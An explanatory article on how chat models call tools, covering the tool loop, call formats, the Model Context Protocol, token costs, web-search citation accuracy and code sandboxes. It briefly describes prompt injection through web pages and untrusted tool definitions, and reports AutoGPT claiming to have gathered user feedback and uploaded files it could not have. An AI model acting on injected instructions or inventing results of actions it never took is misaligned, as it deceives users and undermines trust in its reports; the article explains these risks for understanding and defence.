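# Tool use and code execution in chat, and how it differs from long-running AI agents

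## What tool use is and how it entered chat products

In tool use, a language model's output triggers another program, such as a search engine or a code runner, and that program's output returns to the model as further input. This lets a chatbot report this morning's news, draw a chart from a spreadsheet or produce a picture. Tool use also underlies AI agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, sometimes for hours, with little human direction.

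A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and computes which token is likely to come next. Software adds a token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. The model itself does not run anything it writes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced ChatGPT's first tools, acknowledged that the company's models could only "emit text", and that although this text might contain good instructions, "another process" had to carry them out.

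### The basic terms

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the town swimming pool is open on Monday. The chat application sends the model the question, any earlier conversation and a description of the available tools, in this case a web search. All of this has to fit into the context window, the limited amount of text the model can read at once. The model responds with a tool call, a short text in an agreed format that names the search tool and gives its arguments, here the words to search for. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, detects the call, runs the search and adds the tool result, a few lines from the pool's website, to the context window.

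The model now has a longer text to continue. Suppose the website lists Monday hours but adds that holiday hours differ, and Monday is a public holiday. The model writes a second call, the harness runs a second search that finds a notice that the pool is closed, and the model writes its answer. Because the answer contains no further call, the harness returns control to the user. This cycle is called the tool loop, and each pass through it is a step. A turn is everything from the user's message until control returns to the user. This turn included two searches, but the design would allow two hundred.

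Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the cycle down compactly. At each step the model chooses either a tool call (*d*, *u*), where *d* is the tool and *u* its arguments, or Finish(*y*), which ends the loop with the answer *y*. Running a call has the form

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s′*)

where *s* is the state of the environment before the call, *f* the feedback that the tool returns and *s′* the state afterwards. For the swimming pool *s′* is the same as *s*, since looking up opening hours changes nothing. A call that books a lane or deletes a file does change the state, and the next step starts from the changed one, whether or not the call was a good idea. Much of what separates a chatbot with a search tool from an agent with access to someone's email lies in that second term.

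### Why chat products needed tools

A model learns from training data that ends at a certain date. Until March 2023, ChatGPT's knowledge stopped at September 2021 (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI launches web plugins for ChatGPT*, 2023), so it could not answer a question about the latest Oscars. Nor could it draw on private information, such as a user's own files, because that was not in the training data either.

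Chat models without tools also had trouble with calculation. A model produces the digits of a long multiplication by likelihood, as it does any other text, so the result can look right but be wrong. A Python interpreter avoids this problem if the model writes the right program. Without tools, a chat model also could produce only text. It could explain how to convert a file or book a flight, but the user had to do it. In OpenAI's first user studies, people found the code runner most useful for mathematics, analysing and charting data, and converting files between formats.

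OpenAI also expected tools to make errors easier to catch, because readers can check an answer against its links. In the same post, the company said that testers it had engaged to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent email and carry out prompt injection, in which text from a web page or another input steers the model as though it were an instruction. The company therefore restricted the first tools. The browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and the code ran in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with no internet access and a session that ended with the conversation. This is bounded tool use, in which a user's message starts the loop, the harness restricts it to a fixed set of tools, and a reply in the same conversation ends it.

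### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

Researchers had built such loops before any chat product offered them. OpenAI credited its own WebGPT (2021), which answered questions using a text-based browser, along with GopherCite, BlenderBot 2 and LaMDA from other laboratories. Xu and colleagues trace the field to another group of papers, including ReAct (2022) and Toolformer (early 2023), which got models to identify when a tool would help and to write the request correctly.

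ChatGPT plugins followed on 23 March 2023. Twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart and Wolfram, supplied the first ones, and OpenAI ran two itself, the browser and Code Interpreter. A developer described a plugin in a small file, the user chose which plugins to switch on, and the harness put their documentation into the model's context. In June 2023 OpenAI offered developers the same mechanism as "function calling". A developer lists a program's functions, and the model replies with the name of one and its arguments in a structured format. Code Interpreter became available to all paying ChatGPT subscribers that July. In October 2023 OpenAI added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. The chat model wrote a description of the image, and DALL·E 3 generated it.

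The third-party plugins did badly. Willison (2023), a software developer whose weblog follows these products, was using browsing and Code Interpreter every day by June 2023 but had not found one third-party plugin worth keeping. Willison cited Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can get it faster by clicking on the website. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pairs its GPT-5.6 public rollout with ChatGPT Work*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman later admitted that the plugins failed "because the models weren't ready". Willison's experience suggests that this is only partly true, since the models of 2023 could already search the web and run Python for a user who read the results.

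OpenAI kept changing how ChatGPT connected to other services. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) lists custom chatbots with "Actions" in November 2023, connectors in June 2025, apps later that year, and plugins again in 2026. A change in the models mattered more. In late 2024 OpenAI began selling reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and in April 2025 its o3 model began to call tools during that reasoning. It could search, read the results and search again for missing information before the user saw a reply, and turns with many steps became an ordinary part of chat.

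The tools also became more capable. *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (Willison, 2026) describes a large upgrade to Code Interpreter for which Willison could find no OpenAI documentation. Then, on 9 July 2026, OpenAI split ChatGPT into two modes, Chat and Work. OpenAI (2026) recommended Chat for quick questions and Work, an agent that can stay with a project for hours, for completing tasks from end to end. Willison (2026) found that switching from Chat to Work on a phone also lifted the code sandbox's ban on internet access, which dated from the first plugins.

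The split may not last long. *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience* (Mangalam, 2026) reported the plan to rejoin the two modes on 2 November. By 26 November, a small group of Pro subscribers had the combined version, according to *ChatGPT users may hit limits sooner as OpenAI merges Chat and Work* (Sunil, 2026). Anthropic put its Claude chat and its agent product, Cowork, under one interface in September.

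### AutoGPT, spring 2023

In this account, companies let the loop run a little longer each year, but Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a small games and software company, had tried letting it run alone at the very beginning. His free program, AutoGPT, called OpenAI's GPT-4 over and over. IBM's *What is AutoGPT?* gives its release date as 30 March 2023, one week after OpenAI announced plugins. A similar program, BabyAGI, appeared at about the same time.

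AutoGPT was built from the same parts as the tool loop described above. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an investor's reading of the source code, lists an initial prompt, a set of actions, a history of messages and a workspace where the program could write files and code. The user gave a goal, the model broke it into tasks, and the harness kept prompting the model to work through them without waiting for another message from the user.

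Auto-GPT and BabyAGI attracted a lot of interest. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reported that Auto-GPT received 44,000 stars in seven days on GitHub, the site where programmers share code, and Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* put the figure above 100,000 on 21 April. A star is a bookmark, so it records interest, not use. Fortune (2023) said BabyAGI could plan and carry out a campaign to gain more Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business.

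People who tried the programs on real tasks reported problems. The most detailed account comes from a reviewer for Tom's Hardware, who asked AutoGPT for a three-page website for an invented company. AutoGPT finished in about 45 minutes, after dozens of steps, but the pages were full of made-up facts. The privacy policy listed personal data that the company would collect, although the reviewer had specified that it collected none. In another session, AutoGPT proposed testing a tutorial on a sample of users and about ten seconds later reported that it had revised the text based on their feedback, though it had no way to reach any users. It also reported uploading files to a server for which it had no password. The model had written as if a tool had returned a result when no tool had run.

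BabyAGI failed more plainly. The reviewer wanted five tutorials, but the program wrote one, made a new task list and started again at number one, sometimes on a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It kept doing this until the reviewer stopped it.

In *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why*, Chatterjee found that AutoGPT often got stuck in loops and produced nothing over long stretches. Xiao judged it unfit for real work, and even Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, said it was unclear whether AutoGPT was useful for real tasks. In Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), the journalist Timothy B. Lee concluded that most people had abandoned both programs by the end of 2023.

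The usual story, that the loop ran alone and went in circles, is broadly accurate, with some qualifications. By default, AutoGPT asked permission before each step, though a user could approve a hundred steps at once. In its best-documented failure, it finished the job but the contents were false, which is arguably worse than getting stuck. The evidence is also thinner than the number of articles suggests. Nobody in these accounts measured a success rate, and Lee's account of BabyAGI's inability to follow its own list is not fully independent of the Tom's Hardware review, which is the "early review" he quotes.

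### What changed after 2023

In 2023, models of the same generation were useful every day to someone who asked for one search or calculation and read the result, but of little use when they ran in a loop for dozens of steps without correction. Progress since then has been uneven but large. When Ars Technica tested the agent mode of OpenAI's web browser in 2025, automated tasks tended to stop after a few minutes. Ars Technica's *OpenAI wants its new tool to do your work for you* (2026) recalled that complaint when OpenAI began to advertise projects lasting hours.

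One explanation is that the models improved. Lee argues that GPT-4 would make a small mistake early on, fail to correct it, and produce increasingly confused output as the text lengthened. Lee credits reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error to succeed at tasks, with making later models less prone to this. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), likewise identified training on automatically checkable problems as the major new stage of 2025. Lee also reports that the software company StackBlitz tried early in 2024 to build a product that writes whole applications from one request, but gave up because the models' code was not accurate enough. It tried again with the models of mid-2024, and the product worked. This account comes from a chief executive describing a successful product, but it offers a rough comparison of the same idea with earlier and later models.

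The software around the model also improved. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a badly formatted call, a missing result or one unrepaired error could derail an early agent. It emphasizes the lasting workspaces, reusable procedures and checks on whether the work is done that newer harnesses add. On this view, a 2023 model in a 2026 harness would have gone further than AutoGPT did. Product launches cannot show how much further, because companies change the model and the harness together.

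The difference between AutoGPT and the agents of 2026 could lie in the model, the harness, or how much people check the work along the way. AutoGPT already fits the definition of an agent that Willison (2025) gives in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, which is a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Documentation can establish what the loop consisted of at each date and what each harness allowed. Theory predicts how small error rates add up over many steps, and benchmarks show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Only controlled experiments can vary the training or the tools while keeping everything else the same. Usage data show what people delegate to agents, which may lag well behind what the systems can do. Reports of failures and attacks show what can go wrong once the loop has real permissions, but they seldom include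 the number of runs in which nothing went wrong.

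## How a language model calls a tool, step by step

Developers outside the AI companies write their own harnesses, so the companies have to publish how a tool call works. Mistral AI, a French company, documents the exact text that its models read and write. OpenAI did the same for gpt-oss, a family of models it released in August 2025 for anyone to run. Developers who use the models behind ChatGPT and Claude work a layer above the text, where they send a request to the company's servers and get a data structure back. The two layers are similar, because OpenAI (2025) designed the gpt-oss format, called Harmony, to resemble the interface to its other models. This documentation is good evidence of how a format works, but poor evidence of how often a model gets it wrong.

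### One multiplication as text

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to multiply 1234567 by 8765432. The example in Mistral AI's *Tool Calling* is 2+2, but the steps are the same. First the harness puts a definition of the tool into the prompt. In simplified form it might look like this:

```
{"name": "calculator",
 "description": "Evaluates an arithmetic expression",
 "parameters": {"expression": {"type": "string"}}}
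```

The notation is JSON, which pairs names with values. The last line is the schema, which lists the arguments that the tool accepts and their types. This definition is the only information the model has about how to use the tool. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude receives the schema and later the result, but never the code that produces the result. OpenAI's *Function calling* recommends an "intern test", which checks whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information that the model gets. Definitions also take up room in the context window, and OpenAI bills for them like any other input. OpenAI suggests starting a turn with fewer than 20 functions.

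Mistral's format places the tool's definition between two control tokens that mark the start and end of the tool list, followed by the user's question. A control token is an entry in the model's vocabulary that corresponds to no ordinary text. If a user types out the name of a control token, the software converts those characters into ordinary tokens, so the user cannot forge a tool list or a tool result that way. Control tokens don't protect against prompt injection, because a malicious web page can contain instructions in ordinary text that reach the model inside a genuine tool result.

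If the model now produces an ordinary word or digit, it has begun to answer from memory. If it produces the control token for a tool call, it goes on in the format that it learned in training:

```
{"name": "calculator",
 "arguments": {"expression": "1234567 * 8765432"},
 "id": "q7Rk2mXw9"}
```

The model then outputs a token that ends the output, and generation stops. It has to stop because a result usually comes after a call, so a model that kept writing would probably produce something that looked like a calculator's result. AutoGPT failed in this way when it reported feedback from users it had no way to reach.

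The harness reads the call, checks that a tool named "calculator" exists and that the argument is a string, and passes the expression to a program that does arithmetic. The program returns 10821513087944. The harness appends this number and the call's id to the text, between two more control tokens, and runs the model again on the whole text. This time the model only has to copy fourteen digits. It writes that the product is 10,821,513,087,944 and ends its output without a call, so the harness shows the answer to the user.

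In Harmony, each message has a header that gives its role, such as user or tool, and the model's own messages also have a channel. Reasoning goes to the "analysis" channel, most calls to "commentary" and text for the user to "final". To call a tool, the model names it in the header as the recipient, writes the arguments and ends with token 200012, which is reserved for calls. A completed answer ends with token 200002, so the last token is enough to determine what the harness does next. Harmony also ranks the roles in case instructions conflict, with tool results at the bottom, below the user and the model. The format doesn't enforce this ranking, so it depends on how the model behaves.

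| | Mistral AI | Harmony (gpt-oss) | Anthropic's developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | JSON between two control tokens | Declarations in the developer's message | JSON list sent with the request |
| Tool call | Control token, then name and arguments | Name in the header, arguments in the body | Block with name, arguments and id |
| Sign that a tool should run | The control token for calls | A special final token | The stop reason "tool_use" |
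| Tool result | JSON between two control tokens | Message whose role is the tool's name | Block inside the next user message |

### The loop in pseudocode and notation

In *Tool Use and Function Calling*, a chapter of a textbook on training language models, Lambert writes the harness's side of the loop in about ten lines of Python. The version below adds the checks and limits that a product needs.

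```
context = tool definitions + instructions + user's message
repeat:
    output = model(context)          # runs until a stop token or limit
    add output to context
    if output was cut off:       return control, unfinished
    if output has no tool call:  return output as the answer
    if step limit reached:       return control, unfinished
    for each tool call (d, u) in output:
        if d exists, u is valid and the call is allowed:
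            f = run d with arguments u
        else:
            f = error message
        add f to context, with the call's id
```

Xu and colleagues describe the same loop from the model's side. At step *t* the model chooses an action

*a*ₜ ~ π_θ( · | *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here π_θ is the model with its trained parameters θ, *h*ₜ is the history of the task so far, and *m*ₜ is any separate memory, such as a summary. The sign ~ means that the software draws the action from a probability distribution, so the same question can lead to a different call on another occasion. If the action is a tool call, the harness runs it and the history grows:

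*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

The sign ⊕ means "append", *f*ₜ is the tool's feedback, and *o*ₜ₊₁ is whatever the model can observe of the environment afterwards. The multiplication takes two actions:

*a*₀ = (calculator, "1234567 * 8765432"), with feedback *f*₀ = 10821513087944

*a*₁ = Finish("10,821,513,087,944")

Xu and colleagues call the whole sequence a trajectory, τ, and leave its length open. They also write down what a designer would want from it, which is the highest expected value of

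*R*(*q*, τ, *y*) − λ · Cost(τ)

*R* is the reward for answering question *q* with *y*. The cost may count calls, delay, fees or risk, and λ sets its weight. When λ is zero, fifty calculator calls are as good as one, but when λ is very large, the best policy is to answer from memory and accept the errors. A step limit is a much cruder way to balance reward against cost.

### Who decides when to stop

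Lambert's loop ends only when the model responds without a tool call, so the model controls when the loop stops. The model may have solved the problem, given up or wrongly concluded that the work was done, and the harness cannot determine which from the missing call.

Commercial harnesses can end the loop for more reasons. In Anthropic's interface, the loop continues while the stop reason is "tool_use" and ends on any other, including a refusal, a limit on output tokens, or text the developer has chosen as a stop signal. A token limit can cut the model off halfway through a sentence or a tool call, so the harness should not treat the cut-off output as an answer.

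For web search and some other tools, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, where a single request may lead to several searches. Anthropic caps the number of passes through the loop. When the model reaches the cap, the developer's program receives the unfinished response with the stop reason "pause_turn" and can send the conversation back so the model can continue. A developer can automate this step with one line of code, which lets the same model run for much longer.

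A harness may ask the user for permission before a call and, if the user refuses, return the refusal to the model as the result. Developers can also set rules for tool calls in advance. OpenAI lets them forbid calls, require at least one, or name the function the model must use. Anthropic offers similar settings, but its *Parallel tool use* lists several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that developers cannot force to call a tool.

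The loop can end by accident if the harness fails to recognize a tool call. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the forum of LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, a developer described this happening on questions that needed about five calls or more. The first few calls worked, but then one came through as raw text, and the harness returned it as the answer instead of executing it. This is one developer's experience with one hosting service, and the developer had not found the cause after weeks of trying. It shows a weakness of ending the loop whenever the harness finds no call, since the harness can't tell a parsing error from a finished answer.

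### Invalid calls and error messages

A model writes a call one token at a time, and any token can be wrong. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the usual problems, such as broken JSON, missing fields and values of the wrong type. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives the example of the text "2" where the tool requires the number 2.

Constrained decoding prevents these errors while the model is writing. Software converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which characters can come next. Before each token, it excludes any token the grammar doesn't allow, even one to which the model assigns a high probability. If an argument must be a whole number, for instance, its value cannot start with a quotation mark. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this as "strict" mode, and Anthropic's *Strict tool use* guarantees that the arguments will match the schema. Harmony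 on its own does not guarantee this. OpenAI warns people who run gpt-oss that a schema in the prompt only influences the model, and that they have to enforce the grammar themselves.

The guarantee covers only the form of the call. If the model writes 1234576 instead of 1234567, the call still fits the schema, but the calculator works with the wrong number. OpenAI reports that a badly fitting grammar may also lead a model to produce very long or repetitive text that follows the rules but makes no sense.

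A better model can write worse tool calls. *Better Models*, a developer's post from July 2026, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when calling the editing tool in a harness called Pi, a problem none of the older Claude models had. The edits were usually right, but Pi rejected the calls and prompted the model to try again. One possible reason is that Anthropic trains Claude on thousands of successful runs with its own versions of common tools, including a text editor, and Claude may carry parts of their format over to other tools. Whatever the cause, the result of a tool test depends partly on how closely the harness matches what the model saw in training.

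When a call fails, the harness can return the error message as an ordinary result and let the loop continue. For example, if the model writes the letter x for multiplication, Python raises a syntax error. The message enters the context, and on the next pass the model can replace the x with an asterisk. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user. A message such as "Invalid date: must be in the future" is more useful than "Error 500" because it identifies what the model needs to correct.

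The loop therefore lets the model correct a mistake when the tool returns an error message, provided the model interprets the message correctly. The swapped digits above produced no error message, because the calculator ran normally, and its result looks like any other.

### Several calls at once

One output can contain more than one call. If the user wants two products, the model can request both before the harness runs either. The ids then show which result belongs to which call.

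Anthropic lets the developer decide the order in which to run parallel tool calls. Two multiplications can run at the same time, but a call that writes a file and another that reads it should run in sequence. If the first fails and the harness skips the second, the harness must still return a result for the second, marked as an error, with a short explanation. All the results go back in one message. Anthropic warns that splitting them over several messages "teaches" Claude to stop making parallel calls. This change happens within the conversation, as the model continues the pattern in its context, and involves no training.

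Parallel calls save time and passes through the model, but only when the calls are independent. A search whose wording depends on the result of an earlier one has to wait for it, and much of the work people give to agents consists of steps like that.

### Calls during reasoning

In Harmony, calls to the built-in browser and Python tools normally go to the analysis channel, which also contains the reasoning the model writes before its answer. According to the Python tool definition given to the model, the user will not see the code and a run times out after 120 seconds. In Lambert's example, a user asks for the 50th Fibonacci number. The model plans a short loop, runs it, reads 12586269025 and then writes a reply. The user may see only a one-sentence reply, unless the application also displays the code.

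OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* requires the harness for these models to send the model's reasoning back to it, along with the tool call and result, until the model gives a final answer. Without that reasoning, the model would see the result of a calculation but not the plan behind it. The harness should then drop the old reasoning before the next turn. Newer Claude models keep reasoning from earlier turns by default, which preserves more of the model's work but uses more of the context window.

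### The Model Context Protocol

The calculator in our example is part of the harness, but many useful tools belong to someone else, such as the company that runs a user's calendar or database. If developers wanted to connect ten chat applications to twenty such services, they might have to write 200 separate connectors. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024, each application and each service implements one shared format, so developers would need only thirty implementations.

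A service that supports MCP runs a program called a server, and the harness contains a client that talks to it. In the exchange described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client sends a "tools/list" request, and the server replies with a name, a description and a schema for each tool. The harness puts these into the prompt in whatever format its model expects. When the model calls one of the tools, the client converts the call into a "tools/call" request, and the server returns the result with a flag that indicates whether it is an error. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification requires all these messages to follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for requesting that another program run something. The model does not have to handle these messages, and still reads and writes Harmony, Mistral's format or another of the same kind.

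MCP distinguishes two kinds of error by how useful they are to the model. If the model requests a tool that does not exist, the result is a protocol error. The harness may show this error to the model, but the model probably cannot fix it. A departure date in the past causes a tool execution error, which the harness should pass on so that the model can try again.

The July 2026 version of MCP removed session tracking, which had let a server link a new call to earlier ones. An online shop's server, for example, now returns a basket identifier in a tool result, and the model has to include that identifier whenever it adds an item. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) report that this works better than hidden session data, because the model can see the identifier and use it with other tools. The drawback is that the identifier may be lost if the harness removes old messages from the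 context to save space.

The same version gives a server a standard way to stop mid-call and ask for information or confirmation. The client asks the user, then repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, a database company, welcomed the feature as a way to get the user's approval before a query deletes data.

MCP makes tools easier to add, including tools from people the user has no reason to trust. Outsiders write the definitions of these tools, and that text goes straight into the model's prompt. The specification requires clients to distrust a server's notes about how its tools behave, unless the server is trustworthy. It also says a person "should" always be able to deny a call, but in technical standards "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so an application can comply with MCP without ever asking the user for approval.

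Adoption has been rapid. The maintainers count nearly half a billion downloads a month for their main software kits. Downloads measure developer activity, and developers' systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the count is a poor guide to how many people use the tools.

### What length costs

The model keeps no record of a task between passes except the text in its context, so each pass has to take in all of it. Say the prompt is 2,000 tokens long and every call, with its result and any reasoning, adds 1,500. After *k* calls the model reads 2,000 + 1,500*k* tokens. A run with *n* calls, one after another, takes *n* + 1 passes, the last of which produces the answer, and the total number of input tokens is

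Σ (2,000 + 1,500*k*), for *k* from 0 to *n* = (*n* + 1)(2,000 + 750*n*)

Long runs are expensive because of the *n*² in this formula. With 10 calls, the model reads 104,500 tokens over 11 passes. With 100 calls, it reads about 74 times as many, or 7,777,000 tokens over 101 passes. The table below adds the price of that input for Claude Fable 5.2, using the rates in Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, but leaves out the model's output, which costs extra.

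| Calls | Passes | Context at the end | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3,500 | 5,500 | $0.04 | $0.04 |
| 10 | 11 | 17,000 | 104,500 | $0.84 | $0.19 |
| 100 | 101 | 152,000 | 7,777,000 | $62.22 | $3.05 |

Caching lowers the bill because most of each pass repeats the one before. As a model processes a token, it computes intermediate values that it uses again when processing later tokens. OpenAI explains that its cache stores these values for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, so the next pass only has to process what is new. For Claude Fable 5.2, ordinary input costs $8 per million tokens, writing to the cache costs $10 and reading from it costs $0.20. In the run of 100 calls, the system writes 152,000 tokens to the cache once and reads 7,625,000 from it, and the writes and reads each cost about $1.52. Beyond 100 calls, the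 reads cost more than the writes, and the quadratic growth in cost starts to become noticeable again.

These savings depend on an exact match from the first token onwards. A clock time near the top of the prompt breaks the match on every pass, and changing the tool definitions also breaks it. This is why, under the current version of MCP, servers should list their tools in the same order each time. The cache also expires. Anthropic's default is five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, and a slow tool can easily take longer. If the cache expires after 90 calls, the next pass costs $1.37 instead of about four cents, because the system has to write all 137,000 tokens to the cache again.

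Parallel calls reduce the number of input tokens the model processes. If the ten calls in the example are independent and the model makes them all at once, the run takes two passes and uses 19,000 input tokens instead of 104,500.

Caching doesn't free any space in the context window. It saves the work of processing old tokens again, but they stay in the prompt and the model still refers back to them. A window of 200,000 tokens fits 132 calls of this size, with or without caching. To fit more, a harness has to remove old text or replace it with a summary, which is known as compaction. The prompt then no longer matches the cache from the first changed token onwards, so the system has to process that part again.

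## Web search, code execution and image generation as tools

A calculator returns one correct number for each expression, but the tools most people use in a chatbot are less predictable. A search engine can return pages that contradict each other, a code runner executes whatever program the model writes, and an image generator is another model whose output may not match the request. All of them work through the tool loop, but some results give the model far more information about its mistakes than others.

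### Web search

A search engine returns a list of addresses with titles and excerpts, and in the swimming pool example the excerpts were enough. When the excerpts leave out something important, the model can have the harness load the whole page or look for a word in it, such as "holiday". In OpenAI's interface for developers, the three requests are called "search", "open_page" and "find_in_page". The finished answer links to at least some of the pages that the model used.

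Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied web search by chatbots in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*. They collected 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, xAI's Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, along with the search queries, results and citations behind the answers. They also sent the same 1,000 user prompts to one model from each company.

The models differed widely in how often they searched the web. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts, Grok-4.3 on 766, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584 and GPT-5.3-chat on only 140. Some of this difference comes from the harness, which usually includes instructions on when to search. When given the instructions that normally go to GPT-5.3-chat, OpenAI's o4-mini searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. It still searched more than three times as often as GPT-5.3-chat, so most of the gap between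 those two comes from the models themselves.

More searching did not reliably improve answers. Amani and colleagues took the prompts that had triggered a search, reran them with search off, and had an AI judge score both answers for factual accuracy on a five-point scale. GPT-5.3-chat scored 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.29 with search and 3.41 without. These scores are approximate, since human ratings came within one point of the judge's only 67 to 77% of the time. The models also searched on different prompts, and GPT-5.3-chat may have gained more because it searched only when it had little other information.

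Nearly 80% of the users' prompts had more than 20 words, while almost all the search queries the models wrote had fewer than 15. People who type into a search engine themselves tend to use two to four words. In the chat apps, Claude sent one query at a time and averaged 1.8 per prompt, while ChatGPT often sent several at once and averaged 3.1. The queries grew more specific from one round to the next, with dates, places and names. More of their words also came from results the model had just read, so a wrong date on the first page can end up in the second query.

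The chatbots' search engines also differ. ChatGPT's search engine returned about 14 addresses per query, and DeepSeek's returned about 5. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's, so two chatbots can handle a question equally well and still draw their answers from different sites.

### How often citations support the claim

To test the citations, Amani and colleagues split each answer into single claims, downloaded the pages and had a judge model decide whether a page supported the claim. Human annotators agreed with the judge on 93% of a sample. The citation directly after a claim supported it for 30 to 46% of claims, depending on the platform and setting. Other claims had support in a page cited elsewhere in the answer. In ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14 to 53% had support only in a page that the model received but didn't cite. At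 least 15 to 20% had no support in any page the search returned.

The figure of 30 to 46% is a share of all claims, including many in sentences without a link, so it does not mean that most links are wrong. The unsupported claims are more worrying. In ChatGPT's answers they scored 2.84 for factual accuracy, against 3.47 for claims that the nearest citation supported, and both appear in the same paragraph in the same confident tone. Comparisons between platforms are less reliable, because the researchers used a different judge model for each platform to avoid passing users' conversations to rival companies. Some of the differences may come from the judges.

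*DeepTRACE* (2025), an audit of AI search products, measured whether the citations in their answers were accurate. In three search engines with AI-written answers, 40 to 68% of citations were accurate. A common error was citing an irrelevant page even though a supporting one existed. In "deep research" modes, which run many searches and then write a long report, citation accuracy ranged from 31 to 79%.

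Other benchmarks give higher figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a set of 100 research tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another 100 tasks, drawn from real use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. The questions, products and definitions vary so much between these tests that an average would mean little. Even in the best result, about one citation in seventeen did not support its claim, so it is worth opening a link before relying on it.

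Models sometimes cite web addresses that don't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3 to 13%, while Amani and colleagues found 1 to 2% in their own data. A harness could catch these by requesting every address before it displays the answer. A real page that doesn't support the sentence is much harder to catch, and a page that supports the sentence but is wrong is harder still. The model can open more pages and compare them, but if they have all copied the same mistake, they will appear to confirm it.

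### Code execution and the repair cycle

To run code, the model sends a program or an operating system command. According to Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, Claude gets back whatever the program printed, any error messages and a return code, which is 0 if the program finished normally and another number if it failed.

The sandbox here is a container, a separate Linux system on the company's servers. Claude's container has one processor, 5 GiB each of memory and disk space, and common Python libraries, but no internet access. The container in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* starts with 1 GB of memory, which a developer can raise to 64 GB.

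Suppose a user uploads a shop's sales file and asks for monthly totals. The model guesses the names of the columns:

```
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
print(sales.groupby("month")["amount"].sum())
```

The file has no column called "month", so Python stops, and the tool result ends with the line `KeyError: 'month'`. On the next pass the model prints the list of columns, finds "Order date", "Type" and "Amount", and writes a corrected version:

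```
import pandas as pd
sales = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")
sales["month"] = pd.to_datetime(sales["Order date"]).dt.to_period("M")
print(sales.groupby("month")["Amount"].sum())
```

This version runs. More generally, OpenAI writes in its documentation that a model whose code fails "can keep rewriting and running that code until it succeeds".

Success here means only that the program finished. If the shop enters refunds as positive amounts and marks them in the "Type" column, the totals are too high but the return code is still 0. To catch the error, the model would have to check some of the rows or compare the total with a figure from another source. The repair cycle works well for crashes, but it corrects wrong answers only if the model tests for them.

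How long files and variables last depends on the tool. With the basic version of Anthropic's tool, each script starts Python afresh. The file "sales.csv" is still on the disk, but the variable `sales` is gone, so the corrected program reads the file again. A newer version can keep variables as well. Each request gets a new container unless the developer includes the identifier of an old one. A container stays available for 30 days after its creation. OpenAI deletes a container, along with every file and variable in it, after 20 minutes without use. If a user goes to lunch and then asks for the same chart in blue, the application may have to upload the file again and the model may have to redo the analysis.

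Claude does not receive the list of files that a command has saved for the user, so Anthropic suggests prompting it to list the folder in the same command. If a developer supplies a second environment for running code, Claude sometimes acts as though a file in one also existed in the other. Time limits cause similar problems. In one mode, each block of code has 90 seconds to run, and Anthropic added this limit to a later version of the tool's description so that Claude could plan long jobs around it.

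The consumer apps have their own rules. Willison (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, found that code in ChatGPT's Chat mode still has no internet access and that each conversation starts with an empty file system. Installing extra software packages worked in January 2026 but no longer did in August. Code in Claude's app has slightly more access than code in Anthropic's developer tool. It can download packages from two public collections and copy projects from GitHub, but it can reach few other sites. ChatGPT's Work mode relaxes most of these limits.

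### Programs that call other tools

A search tool accepts a query and an image generator accepts a description, but a code runner accepts any program that fits within its time and memory limits. Besides the usual calculations, charts and file conversions, it can therefore do jobs for which nobody has built a tool. Code can also help a model examine images. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can use Python to crop, enlarge or rotate a picture and to read individual pixels. A few lines of code can, for example, crop and enlarge a street sign that is too small to read in the original photograph.

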